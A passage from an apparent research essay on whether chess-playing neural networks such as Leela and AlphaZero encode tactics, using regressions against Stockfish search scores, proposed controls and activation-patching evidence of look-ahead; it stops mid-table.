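The network is the same in every row, and only Stockfish improves. By the third row, the unexplained share has halved. The derivation does not depend on how the network computes its value. A panel of grandmasters who judged each position at a glance would produce the same figures if their errors had the same variance.

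The table uses the search score alone, but adding static terms to the regression doesn't remove the effect. If the 0.6 row is the static score and deeper search only removes errors, the static score adds nothing once the deeper score is known. The searches with errors of 0.3 and 0.1 would then account for about 25% and 49% of the static gap. An analyst could easily report that tactics explain half the gap, even though the model contains no tactics.

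A shrinking residual does show that the network has information about the position that the static terms lack. If the network had copied the static score, errors included, its value would be x₀ plus noise, and no search score could improve the fit. Search scores can improve it only if the network avoids some of the static terms' mistakes. The extra information may be tactical or positional, and the network may have obtained it in any of the ways above.

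The assumption of independent errors also matters, and it is doubtful for recent versions of Stockfish because they are trained on Leela's data. The announcement of Stockfish 19 describes hundreds of billions of training positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. If Leela overrates some type of position, Stockfish may have learned to overrate it as well.

Shared errors make the two scores agree more than their accuracy warrants. In the row with a search error of 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors would lower the unexplained share from 24% to 13%, which is less than the 17% that a perfect search would leave. Stockfish 8 avoids this problem because it is older than Leela, which is another reason to use it for the main comparison.

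### Four shapes of curve

Plotting the unexplained share against search depth gives a residual curve. Here are four possible curves, all invented, from regressions that include the static terms and one search correction at a time:

| Shape | Static | Quiescence | Depth 4 | Depth 12 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40% | 40% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Drop at quiescence, then flat | 40% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 24% |
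| Steady fall | 40% | 35% | 29% | 22% | 17% |
| Minimum, then a rise | 40% | 28% | 10% | 22% | 25% |

A flat curve suggests that the network's disagreement with the static terms has little to do with what Stockfish finds by searching. The disagreement may come from positional judgement, static rules that the regression left out, or the network's own mistakes. But the curve will also be flat if the sample contains only quiet positions, where search barely changes the score. A flat curve is therefore evidence against amortized tactics only if the search corrections vary enough that they could explain some of the disagreement.

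A network that accounts for captures in progress and little else would probably produce a residual that drops at quiescence and then stays flat. This pattern would fit McGrath and colleagues' argument that AlphaZero's network has to score half-finished exchanges, but it would be weak evidence of look-ahead, since a simple learned rule about recaptures could produce most of the drop. Deeper searches find forks and mating attacks, and if those corrections don't improve the fit, the network's value probably doesn't reflect them.

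A steady fall in the residual is the result most likely to impress people, but it is the least useful for distinguishing between the explanations. A network that looks ahead could produce it, as could one with a large stock of tactical patterns. Positional facts that emerge slowly from the search would also produce it, and the shared-truth model produces it from a shrinking search error alone. Running Stockfish to depth 30 would extend the curve without separating these explanations. Separating them requires controls that change the evaluator or the positions while keeping the other conditions the same.

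The minimum followed by a rise is more interesting because the simple shared-truth model can't produce it if search keeps getting more accurate with depth. It may mean that the network accounts for short tactics but misses long ones. For example, the deep search score could be the sum of three uncorrelated parts: a static part with a variance of 0.6, short tactics with 0.3 and long tactics with 0.2. The network's value could then be the sum of the same static part, the same short tactics and an unrelated error with a variance of 0.1, for a total variance of 1.

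The static part alone leaves 40% of the value unexplained. Adding a depth-4 correction that contains exactly the short tactics leaves 10%. A depth-12 correction contains both kinds of tactics, and the regression must give both the same weight. It explains 0.3² / (0.3 + 0.2) = 18% of the variance, compared with 30% for the depth-4 correction, so the unexplained share rises to 22%. The deeper search predicts the network less well because it evaluates the position more accurately.

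The rise appears only because each depth has its own regression. Keeping the depth-4 correction while adding the depth-12 one would hide it.

A rise may have a less interesting cause, such as a conversion curve that fits badly at large depths or a flaw in the evaluator that deeper search exploits. Minimax keeps the best score it can find for each side, so a search that reaches more positions has more chances to settle on one that the evaluator overrates. One should repeat the analysis with a different evaluator before interpreting a rise.

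### The best-matching depth

A minimum at depth 4 would not by itself show that the network searches four plies ahead. In the example above, depth 4 was the best match because of which tactics the value included, regardless of how the network arrived at them. A table of memorized patterns covering every tactic up to four plies long would give the same minimum.

In the shared-truth model, the best-matching depth is the largest one tested. For the same network, a researcher who stopped at depth 12 would find the best match at 12, and one with enough computing time to reach depth 20 would find it at 20.

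The best-matching depth can also be an artefact of averaging. Suppose the mean squared errors at depths 2, 6 and 10 are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40 for half the positions, and 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10 for the other half (these numbers are also invented). The averages are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25, so depth 6 matches best overall, although half the positions match best at depth 2 and the other half at depth 10.

The choice of evaluator also matters. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* reports that Stockfish with NNUE had to search about 81,000 nodes to match Leela's playing strength, and a different number to match the same opponent with its handcrafted evaluation. The equivalent amount of search therefore depends on both programs, and so does a best-matching depth. A best-matching depth is also measured in Stockfish's nominal depth, which doesn't correspond to a fixed number of plies, let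 alone to a number of layers in a network. Determining how far a network looks ahead, if it does, requires experiments that intervene on its activations.

### When the network is wrong

Some of the residual will remain even with the deepest search. The simplest reason is that the network makes mistakes. A single forward pass can miss a tactic or misjudge an unfamiliar position. The Leela Chess Zero project acknowledges that its older convolutional networks had trouble with positional and tactical ideas involving squares far apart on the board.

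Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) give clearer examples in *Diversifying AI*. They tested AlphaZero on positions composed to trick engines, including several based on a position associated with the physicist Roger Penrose. In one drawn position, White has only two legal moves. The raw values from a version of AlphaZero with a shortened training run predicted a win for White after either move, and AlphaZero's own search corrected this to a draw. If Stockfish's search also returned a draw, the remaining residual would be the network's error.

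In the original Penrose position, the network's raw values again predicted a win, but this time AlphaZero's search predicted a loss. White can in fact draw by moving the king to any neighbouring white square. A network and a search can therefore disagree when both are wrong.

Zahavy and colleagues then let AlphaZero play training games from such positions, without giving it the solutions. In the Penrose examples, the retrained network's raw values were accurate. But the improvement didn't carry over well to a different type of position. When the researchers divided the 53 puzzles at random, AlphaZero trained on 36 and solved 15 of the other 17. When they instead held out the original Penrose position and its variations, AlphaZero solved only 2 of 17. AlphaZero used search in these tests, but the results suggest that large errors will be most common in positions unlike those in the training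 games.

### Expected results and best play

A remaining residual does not necessarily mean that either score is wrong, because the two estimate slightly different things. The network learned to predict how games end, whereas Stockfish's search would return the result of perfect play if it could reach the end of the game.

The network's training games contain imperfect moves, some of them deliberate. To explore more of the game, AlphaZero picks its first 30 moves in each training game at random, in proportion to how often its search visited them (Zahavy et al.). The value therefore reflects how games between players of that strength and style are likely to turn out.

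Take a position that is drawn only if Black finds five difficult moves in a row, and suppose that players in the training games find each one 90% of the time. Black survives in 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of games and loses the other 41%. The correct value for the network is v = 0.41 in White's favour. The correct score for best play is 0. (The figures are invented, but many real positions are easier for one side to play than for the other.)

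Deeper search can increase this kind of residual. At a shallow depth, Stockfish may miss Black's defence and score the position in White's favour, as the network does. At depth 20 it finds all five moves and returns 0.00, so the disagreement grows. Such positions would add to a rise at the end of the residual curve even if the network made no mistakes about its training games.

Fitting the conversion curve separately at each depth removes only the average difference between the two kinds of estimate. If most positions with a score of 0.00 have values close to zero, the curve will convert 0.00 to roughly zero, and the difficult defence will still leave a residual of about 0.41.

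The difference would be more obvious in a network trained on human games. Maia-3, a family of models that Monroe and colleagues trained on Lichess blitz games, takes both players' ratings as inputs and has a value head that predicts the result. Its value for the same board can therefore change with the players, and it should, because beginners lose positions that masters hold easily. Stockfish does not take ratings as input. Leela's self-play games involve much stronger players, so the difference should be smaller for its networks, but nobody seems to have measured it.

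### When the search is wrong

The opposite happens in the fortress that Leela built against Stockfish, where the network's value is closer to the result than the search's score. Monroe and Chalmers identify king to g7 as the only drawing move, and their network's policy head gives it a probability of 92.8%. From Leela's side, with a draw counted as 0, the value head's probabilities give v = −0.19, while Stockfish's score of +7 after 11 billion nodes converts to about −0.86 on the Lichess curve.

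Searching deeper doesn't correct Stockfish's score in a fortress. Stockfish has extra material but no way to break through, so every line it searches ends in another position where it still has the extra material. The evaluator scores all of these positions highly, and minimax passes the high score back. The fifty-move rule would eventually end the game, but only after 50 moves by each side (100 plies) without a capture or pawn move, and one spare pawn move restarts the count.

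Monroe and Chalmers chose this position to illustrate their network's strengths, so it can't show how often networks understand fortresses better than search engines do. A drawn game also doesn't prove that Stockfish had no win. The evidence for networks is weaker on the 53 puzzles of Zahavy and colleagues, which include fortresses as well as Penrose positions. With 20 minutes per move, Stockfish 15 solved 56.6% of them and AlphaZero, with its search, solved 45.3%. With two minutes, Stockfish 15 solved 42.3%. Stockfish 8, the version proposed for the main comparison, solved only 32.2% even with 20 minutes.

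It is unclear whether current engines still misjudge the position from Monroe and Chalmers. The game is from around September 2024, since Uski's *LCZero* dates another game from the same final to 9 September. Stockfish has had at least two major releases since then. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026) dates the release build of Stockfish 18 to 31 January 2026. The Stockfish 18 announcement claims that the engine evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions" and credits refinements to the search, including "Correction History", which adjusts evaluations according to patterns found during the search. It gives no test results for fortresses, and the Stockfish 19 announcement doesn't mention fortresses.

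Tournament games before Stockfish 18 suggest that the weakness was real but uncommon. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) covers a Top Chess Engine Championship match between Stockfish and Leela. Two games ended in a queen-against-rook fortress, and in one of them Stockfish's score indicated a win for a while. The summary also mentions a game in which Stockfish's score indicated a win while Leela's stayed close to zero, and calls disagreements of that size quite rare in recent finals.

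No published test of the 2024 position on Stockfish 18 or 19 has turned up. Running the test to 11 billion nodes would take about 37 minutes at the speed *Neural Networks for Chess* measured for Stockfish 14, about 5 million nodes per second. A score near 0.00 would show that the newer engine handles this fortress, though it might still fail on others.

Fortresses are probably too rare to account for much of the residual in a sample of ordinary games. The difference between −0.19 and −0.86 gives a squared error of about 0.45. If one position in a thousand were a fortress like this (a guess), and the network's value had a variance of 0.4, fortresses would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the unexplained share. If 15% or 20% of the variance remains unexplained after a deep search, most of it must come from something else. The network's own errors and the difference between expected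 results and best play are more likely sources.

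## Controls that separate tactics from better evaluation

Six controls can help decide whether search shrinks the residual because the network has learned tactics or because it evaluates positions well. Each changes a single part of the comparison, such as the sample, the evaluator or the network, so that the result should differ depending on which explanation is right. None can distinguish a network that looks ahead from one that has memorized tactical patterns, because both could produce the same values. Several have partial precedents, mostly in studies of how networks choose moves, but nobody seems to have applied them to regressions on a network's value.

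### Quiet and unquiet positions

The simplest control is to group positions by the size of their quiescence correction, |S_q − S₀|, and measure how much a deep search score reduces the squared error in each group. In an invented example, 20% of positions are unquiet, and the deep score lowers their mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.10. In the quiet 80%, the error falls only from 0.05 to 0.045. Overall, the deep score removes 38% of the static score's mean squared error, and 88% of that reduction comes from the unquiet positions.

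If adding the deep search score helps only in unquiet positions, that would point to tactics. If the network's advantage were positional judgement, the deep score should help in quiet positions too, because deep search can reach the later consequences of a weak pawn or a bad bishop. The test needs the deep score rather than S_q because S_q equals S₀ in quiet positions, so any improvement from adding S_q has to come from the unquiet ones.

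Positions that this test classifies as quiet can still contain tactics. The knight-fork position has a quiescence correction of zero, yet White wins a rook. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, use a stricter filter to choose training positions for an engine that plays xiangqi, or Chinese chess. They discard positions where a king is in check, where the static score differs from the quiescence score by more than 60 centipawns, or where the static score differs from an ordinary search score by more than 70 centipawns. The last condition removes knight forks.

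Similar thresholds would divide a chess sample into positions with a capture pending, positions where a four-ply search finds another tactic, and calm positions. If the error also decreases in the calm positions, tactics can't fully explain the decrease.

The share will be smaller in calm positions partly because the corrections there are small. The regression weight on the correction is a fairer comparison, since selecting positions by the size of a predictor doesn't in itself change the slope. But random error in the search scores shrinks the weight, by about half if it makes up half the variance of the calm corrections.

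*Giraffe* provides a simple precedent for separating out tactics. Its move-prediction network ranked the best move first in 46% of test positions, but in only 28% when the test set excluded positions where the best move was a winning capture. Easy captures evidently raised the average. However, quiet positions often offer several reasonable moves, so even a network with no particular skill at captures would do worse on them. A regression on the value avoids this problem because it doesn't involve guessing a move.

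### A search that counts only material

The next control replaces the evaluator with a material count. Let M₀ be the material balance on the board and M_d the balance after a search to depth d that scores positions by material alone. The difference M_d − M₀ measures the material one side can win by force, using very little positional knowledge. The two examples worked by hand earlier used this kind of search, which gave −9 for the queen recapture and +5 for the fork.

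The regression keeps the full static score and the handcrafted terms, then adds the material correction, followed by the ordinary deep correction. In the earlier invented example, static terms explained 64% of the variance and deep search raised this to 85.3%, a rise of 21.3 points. If adding only the material correction raised it to 79%, that correction would account for 15 of those points, or 70% of what search contributed, and tactics would be the natural explanation. If it raised the figure only to 67%, most of the contribution would come from positional judgements at the ends of the lines.

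The material search should be short, perhaps four plies followed by captures. Positional weaknesses such as a trapped rook eventually lose material, so a long search would count them as tactics. A short search, however, scores a sound sacrifice as a loss unless the mate or the recovered material comes within range, and it scores winning a pawn as a gain even when the capture ruins the position. The material share is therefore more likely to understate short tactics than to overstate them.

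A separate program that tries every move is better for this control than a modified Stockfish, because Stockfish's pruning margins are tuned to its own evaluation. With 30 moves per position, a four-ply search has 810,000 lines, which is manageable for a few thousand positions.

Using material counts to sort a network's residual is a proposal, though counting material is as old as chess programming. Tan and Watkinson Medina come fairly close with an evaluator made only of piece-square tables, which give each piece a fixed value for each square. Such tables would be a good intermediate step between counting pieces and using Stockfish 8's full evaluation.

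### Pairs that differ by one tactic

A more direct test compares two positions with nearly the same static score but different tactical outcomes. One such pair is the knight-fork position and the same position with Black's king on h8 instead of g8. In the second position, the knight's move to e7 attacks the rook without giving check, so the rook can escape.

The value might change simply because a king on h8 is slightly better or worse than one on g8. To allow for this, one can make the same king move with White's knight on e3, from where it can't reach e7 in one move. A depth-1 material search gives these scores:

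| | Black's king on g8 | Black's king on h8 |
|---|---|---|
| White's knight on d5 | +5 | 0 |
| White's knight on e3 | 0 | 0 |

The quantity to measure is a difference of differences:

D = [v(d5, g8) − v(d5, h8)] − [v(e3, g8) − v(e3, h8)].

An evaluation that adds separate scores for the knight's square and the king's square gives D = 0 exactly. A network that has learned the fork should give a clearly positive D.

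The test needs thousands of pairs of positions, because a single fork is weak evidence. A program could take positions from games, move or remove one piece, and keep each pair in which the static score changes by less than 0.2 pawns and the searched score by more than 2 pawns (proposed thresholds). It could then regress the change in the network's value on the change in the converted search score. The slope would be near 1 if the value fully reflected the tactics and near 0 if it didn't reflect them at all.

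Researchers have made similar edits before. As Sandmann and colleagues describe, Jenner and colleagues altered positions slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, and kept the alterations that strongly affected Leela's output but barely affected a weaker network's. That selection suited their experiments on the policy network, but it would make this control circular because the value would follow the tactics by design, so the pairs should be chosen from Stockfish's scores alone. Monroe and Chalmers removed the pawn that made a rook trap possible and compared the values before and after, but that was a single example, and a trapped rook is as much a positional weakness as a tactic.

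Edited positions have no game history, so the network must either be given copies of the current board in place of the history or use weights that don't need one. Edited positions may also be unlike those in the training games. Pairing real positions that match on every handcrafted term avoids this second problem, but real positions with similar scores usually differ in many other ways.

### The same regressions on other networks

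Another control uses the same positions and search scores but changes the network. The candidates are early checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training), small networks, and Stockfish's NNUE without search.

Search can explain more of the gap at each successive checkpoint even if the network has learned no tactics, because any network that becomes more accurate will agree better with an accurate search. The shared-truth model from the previous section predicts this trend without tactics. With error variances of 0.6 for the static score and 0.1 for the deep score, the share of the gap that search explains rises from 21% to 49% as the variance of the network's own error falls from 1.0 to 0.2.

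If later checkpoints improve mainly in positions with pending captures or short combinations, they have probably learned tactics. An even improvement across all positions suggests better evaluation in general. A very small network trained on the same game results can serve as a baseline. If it shows a large share of the effect, the effect doesn't require elaborate tactical knowledge.

McGrath and colleagues set the precedent for using checkpoints by tracking AlphaZero's concepts through training, but they didn't use search scores. For NNUE, the closest work is *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), which compares the network with Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation. It fits a linear model of the handcrafted concepts and estimates how much each one contributes, averaged over all combinations of the others. The paper reports that the network can detect certain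 threats statically. NNUE has only a few layers, so detecting these threats evidently doesn't require a deep network.

NNUE isn't a network without tactics, however. Because its training labels came from searches, *Chess AI* calls it a "search depth multiplier".

The Stockfish version also matters, because Stockfish 16.1 added a second network for easily decided positions and its static scores can come from either network. The code described in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260614-0758* (2026) includes threat features among the network's inputs, so a recent NNUE receives some tactical information as input. An older network, called directly so that Stockfish can't switch to its handcrafted evaluation, is easier to interpret.

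### Why engine programmers train on quiet positions

Many engine programmers would doubt that a network's value reflects many tactics. In the 2018 forum discussion *chess evaluation neural network design*, Shawul wasn't convinced that networks could solve "even shallow tactics". He planned to play out the captures on a contested square, starting with the least valuable attacker, and run the network only on the quiet position at the end.

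Álvaro Begué replied that the network shouldn't handle any tactics, because search would. He thought the many layers of a network like AlphaZero's learned things such as whether a bishop has good squares to move to or a king can stop a passed pawn. He said his intuitions were mostly not based on evidence. Neither programmer reported a test of what a trained network had learned about tactics.

Some later evidence came from training NNUE. In *Why NNUE trainer requires an online qsearch on each training position?*, the Stockfish contributor Tomasz Sobczyk recalled in 2022 that training on unquiet positions had made the networks about 100 Elo weaker. Stockfish's trainer therefore skipped positions where the best move was a capture or the king was in check, which removed 20% to 40% of the data. nkg114mc, who had asked the question, had seen a loss of 60 to 80 Elo with a linear evaluation in another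 engine. In *Tactics in training data*, Jonathan Kreuzer also found that removing positions with immediate tactics helped.

*Dev Builds » 20221221-0614* (Xu, 2022) describes a more elaborate filter, which ran a depth-6 search on about half of one dataset and discarded positions where either of the two best moves was a capture. A later filter, described in NextChessMove's *Update default net to nn-dabb1ed23026.nnue*, removed more positions with only one good move but no longer used the depth-6 search to remove captures from those data.

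Tan and Watkinson Medina make the strongest claim, that unquiet positions drastically ruin training. Their network played about 100 Elo better than the handcrafted evaluation it replaced, but they report no result for a network trained without filtering out those positions, so their result doesn't show that filtering caused the gain.

All these engines run a small network at the end of a search that has already resolved the captures. Paradigm's *About the Chess Competition*, the rules of a contest for small networks, prescribes the same arrangement to prevent "tactical blind spots". A network in this role rarely has to score a half-finished exchange, so learning about exchanges uses capacity it needs for other things. The Elo losses are good evidence that quiet-only training suits such engines, but they don't show that a larger network can't learn tactics.

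The ChessBench and Leela transformers have since solved more than 90% of puzzles without a tree search, which is hard to reconcile with Shawul's doubt in its general form. He was right that such networks are unreliable, though, and an engine still benefits from adding a search. Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles where an earlier layer of Leela favoured a winning move but the final policy did not. They found that 45.6% of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. Leela is particularly weak at sacrifices, which occur in 57% of these failures on the general puzzle set and in 26% of the puzzles it solves.

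Quiet-only training also makes NNUE a useful contrast with Leela. The filter that Sobczyk describes would exclude the queen recapture from the training data, because the best move is a capture, but could keep the knight fork, where the best move is a quiet check. NNUE might misevaluate the recapture but still evaluate the fork correctly. Leela, which was trained on complete games, should handle both. If S_q reduced Leela's residual much more than NNUE's, better evaluation in general would be a poor explanation, because NNUE is also a much better evaluator than the handcrafted terms. This comparison is also a proposal, and it depends on the release, because the later filter for positions with only one good move might remove the fork as well.

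### Errors shared with a shallow search

Shallow searches make mistakes that deeper ones correct. A four-ply search may win a pawn, for example, without noticing that the capturing piece can't get back out. A network that has learned what short searches find may make some of the same mistakes. The regression that tests for this is

v̂ = b + βx_D + γ(x_s − x_D),

where x_D is a very deep search score and x_s a shallow one. If the deep score is close to the truth, the difference x_s − x_D is roughly the shallow search's error. A network whose errors have nothing to do with those of the shallow search should have γ = 0, and one that repeats some of them should have a positive γ.

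The network may also share mistakes with the static evaluation, such as overrating an extra pawn in a drawn endgame, and a shallow search does not correct many of these. The static terms should therefore stay in the regression, and γ should still be positive if the network has learned short tactics. A γ of zero would not rule out tactics, because the network might have learned them accurately, without the shallow search's mistakes.

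Noise in the deep score can imitate shared errors. When x_D is wrong, the shallow score contains some extra information about the true value, so the regression gives it a positive weight even if the network shares none of its errors. Suppose, as in the shared-truth model, that the true value has a variance of 1 and that the shallow and deep scores have independent errors with variances B_s and B_D. If the network repeats a fraction k of the shallow search's errors, then (leaving out the static terms)

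γ = [(1 + kB_s)(1 + B_D) − 1] / [(1 + B_s)(1 + B_D) − 1].

With B_s = 0.6, this gives:

| Error variance of the deep score | γ if the network repeats none of the errors | γ if it repeats 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

A measured γ of about 0.3 could thus mean that the network repeats 30% of the shallow search's errors, or that it repeats none and the deep score is noisy. Noise can have this effect only if the deep search makes new errors. If the deep search only corrected some of the shallow search's errors and left the rest, the shallow score would add no information beyond the deep score, and γ would be zero for a network that shared no errors with the shallow search. Real searches probably fall between these cases. Comparing the deep scores of two engines would give a rough estimate of the noise, but it would miss any errors that both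 engines make.

No published study seems to have run this regression. A forum poster in *Games for Training NNUE?* suggests training a network on positions whose evaluation changes drastically between depths 15 and 20. Selecting positions in a similar way would help here, because x_s and x_D are nearly equal in most positions. But it would also favour positions where the deep score happens to be wrong, which would increase the noise.

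### Endgame tablebases

Tablebases remove this noise because their results are exact. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that Lichess offers free access to tables for up to seven pieces, through a public API and as a download. In the regression above, the exact result t (1, 0 or −1) replaces x_D. Fitting the regression with x_D and with t on the same endgames would show how much of γ came from noise in the deep score.

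The published comparisons of Leela with tablebases look at moves, not values. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested two checkpoints of a Leela network on all the nontrivial endgames with three or four pieces. The weak checkpoint came after only 60 updates from random play, and the strong one was the best available in May 2021. They counted a mistake whenever the chosen move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. These are the error rates for three of the endgames, calculated from their counts:

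| Endgame | Weak, policy only | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong, policy only | Strong, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 10.0% | 0.88% | 0.44% | 0.009% |
| Queen against rook | 8.9% | 0.24% | 0.25% | 0.003% |
| Rook against rook | 7.3% | 0.25% | 0.010% | 0% |

In queen against rook, the strong checkpoint without search makes about as many mistakes as the weak one with 400 simulations. In the other two endgames, it makes far fewer. Training therefore reduced mistakes about as much as search did, or more, but the counts can't show whether the network learned tactics or better general rules for these endgames.

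The length of the win doesn't seem to be the main source of difficulty. In queen against rook, the strong policy's error rate was higher at distances to mate that are rare in the tablebase. Haque and colleagues leave counting such positions in the training games to future work. Haque's thesis, also called *On the Road to Perfection*, extends the tests to five pieces.

They also leave the accuracy of the value head to future work, but their examples show that it can be wrong. In one position it rated a king move that draws at 0.91 and one that wins at 0.85. They chose these examples because the engine had made mistakes, so we can't tell from them how common such errors are.

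Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, come closest to separating tactics from evaluation in positions with known results. They took won positions in which Black has only a king and a pawn, and recorded whether White was attacking the pawn. When White has a rook, their figures imply that Leela's policy spoils the win in about 0.14% of positions where the pawn is under attack and 1.6% where it is safe. Its error rate is therefore about 11 times lower when capturing the pawn may be enough. Stockfish shows the same pattern less strongly, with error rates of about 1.2% and 4.5% respectively.

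The comparison with Stockfish needs caution because Sadmine and colleagues limited it to a rating of 2850, below its full strength. Stockfish also has no policy head, so what they call its raw policy presumably involves at least a minimal search. The pattern for Leela is much weaker in some endgames. With a queen and rook against the pawn, its error rate is about 1.0% when the pawn is under attack and 1.3% when it is safe.

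Exact results give the outcome under perfect play, which can differ from the expected result of a game. In a draw that is hard to hold, the network's value and the shallow score may both be too high for the same side, even if the network has learned nothing from short tactics. This should matter little in the simplest endgames, where the strong checkpoint with 400 simulations hardly ever makes a mistake, but it could matter more with six or seven pieces. Anyone running the test should also check whether the project used tablebases to correct its training results, because the network would then have learned the exact answers directly.

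Findings from endgames carry over to the middlegame only in part. Forks, skewers and races to promote a pawn occur with few pieces on the board, but mating attacks with several pieces and long chains of exchanges on one square mostly don't. King safety, an important term in handcrafted evaluation, hardly matters in endgames. The published tests also cover all legal positions or a random sample of them, including many that would never arise in a game, so it would be better to sample endgames from real games. If γ stayed positive with exact results, the network can share errors with shallow search, but the size of γ in the middlegame would still be unknown. Repeating the test with three to seven pieces would show whether γ changes steadily as pieces are added, though extrapolating the trend to 25 pieces would be a guess.

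### Outcomes and readings

If the controls disagree, the paired positions deserve the most weight. Each pair changes the tactic while keeping the rest of the position almost the same, and the comparison requires only knowing which position contains the tactic, not an accurate deep score.

| Control | Result that points to tactics | Result that points to better evaluation | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
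| Quiet and unquiet positions | Deep search reduces errors only where a capture or short combination is available | Errors fall in calm positions too | Small corrections consist largely of noise |
| Material-only search | A short material search supplies most of the improvement | Most of the improvement requires the full evaluator | Positional weaknesses that soon cost material |
| Paired positions | The value changes with the tactic | The value hardly changes | Edits that also change something else |
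| Other networks | Later checkpoints improve mainly in tactical positions | Improvement is even across positions | The share rises with accuracy in any case |
| Shallow-search errors | γ is positive with static terms included | γ is near zero, though accurate tactics would also give this | Noise in the deep score |
| Tablebases | γ stays positive with exact results | γ falls to zero, with the same reservation | Positions that are hard to play correctly |

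## Evidence of look-ahead inside the network

Telling look-ahead apart from learned patterns requires a test that changes the network's internal activations during a forward pass and measures the effect on the output. If the network uses a representation of a future move, damaging that representation should make the output worse than similar damage elsewhere would. Neither the mate-threat probe on AlphaZero nor the ChessBench experiment on the number of layers included such a test.

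### Puzzles that a weak network can't solve

Leela's T82 network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its score for a move depends only on the final activations of the piece's starting square and its target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

The test puzzles came from a set of 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions are at least three moves long, counting each side's turn as a move. A puzzle was discarded if a small Leela network with 390,000 parameters gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. To keep the line close to forced, T82 also had to give each of the solver's moves at least 50%, and the small network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

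In one puzzle, White plays a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook mates on h4. Such sacrifices are common in the selected set. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects Jenner and colleagues report are generally weaker in the other 17%. The results therefore come from difficult puzzles with one clear solution, which are rare in the ordinary games one would sample for a regression.

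### Swapping activations between two boards

Activation patching measures how much the output depends on one part of the network. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made one small change to the board, chosen as described earlier, that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10%. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activations of one square after one layer with those from the altered board.

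They measured the damage as the fall in the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)). In the early layers, the altered square matters most because it is the only part of the input that changed. In the middle layers, the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) becomes important, and in the late layers the target square of the first move matters most.

After layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect from patching any square other than the altered square and the two target squares. That effect averaged only 0.55, even though choosing the largest of about 60 effects biases this average upward.

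This shows that the output depends on information stored at h4, but not that the information represents a rook arriving there. It could represent a static fact, such as h4 being a weak point in Black's position. Experiments on the attention heads make the static explanation less likely.

### How information about later moves reaches the first move

Each attention head has 4,096 weights, one for each pairing of the 64 squares, that control how much information each square takes from every square. One head, called L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often passes information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the weight between those two squares to zero, a procedure called ablation. This lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect, except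 in puzzles whose first two moves land on different squares, where it had a larger one.

Other heads have weights that follow the moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from passing information out of its target square, except back to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the move, but it could not use these heads to work out what the rook would attack afterwards. They used only puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, so that the network still had later moves to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

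Static patterns alone do not easily explain this result, because the rook is not yet on the square in question. A pattern that included where the rook could move and what would follow would already be a form of look-ahead.

A probe also identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues gave the probe the first move's target square and selected puzzles with one clear continuation, so the accuracy would be lower in most positions.

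### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, the solver's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's target square affects the output in most types of puzzle. The effect for the seventh move is small, and a probe finds its target square only slightly more accurately than in a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The experiment follows one solution, while a search also examines the alternatives at every turn, so looking seven moves ahead in this sense isn't equivalent to a seven-ply search.

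The effects are largest when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the solver continues on a different square, as in the sacrifice on g6. They are smaller when all three moves land on different squares, and smallest when the solver captures on the square where the opponent has just moved. When all three moves land on one square, as in a simple exchange, patching can't separate the third move from the first. The evidence of look-ahead is therefore weakest for the captures and recaptures that quiescence search resolves. If S_q explains part of the static gap, these experiments give little reason to attribute that part to look-ahead.

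Head L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or three to five, which suggests a reusable mechanism more than a table of memorized positions. It matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in other puzzles. But Cruz says the experiments can't show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

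Cruz also tested whether the network compares different lines. The test required puzzles with two plausible first moves, each with a probability of at least 30% and its own clear continuation. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move of one line often raised the odds of the first move of the other, as one would expect if the network weighed the two lines against each other. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, and each group Cruz plots contains only 36 to 111 puzzles.

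Neither study shows that the network performs anything like minimax, which chooses the opponent's best reply. Probes can identify the target square of an opponent's move, but patching that square has no strong effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the opponent's reply is obvious in their puzzles, which they selected partly because it was.

### Playing strength by layer

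Sandmann and colleagues tested what the network would play if it stopped after a given layer. They removed the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the policy head, which is a version of a technique called the logit lens. They then held a tournament between the resulting players, using another Leela policy network rated 2292 to set the rating scale.

| Policy read out after | Elo |
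|---|---|
| Input processing only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
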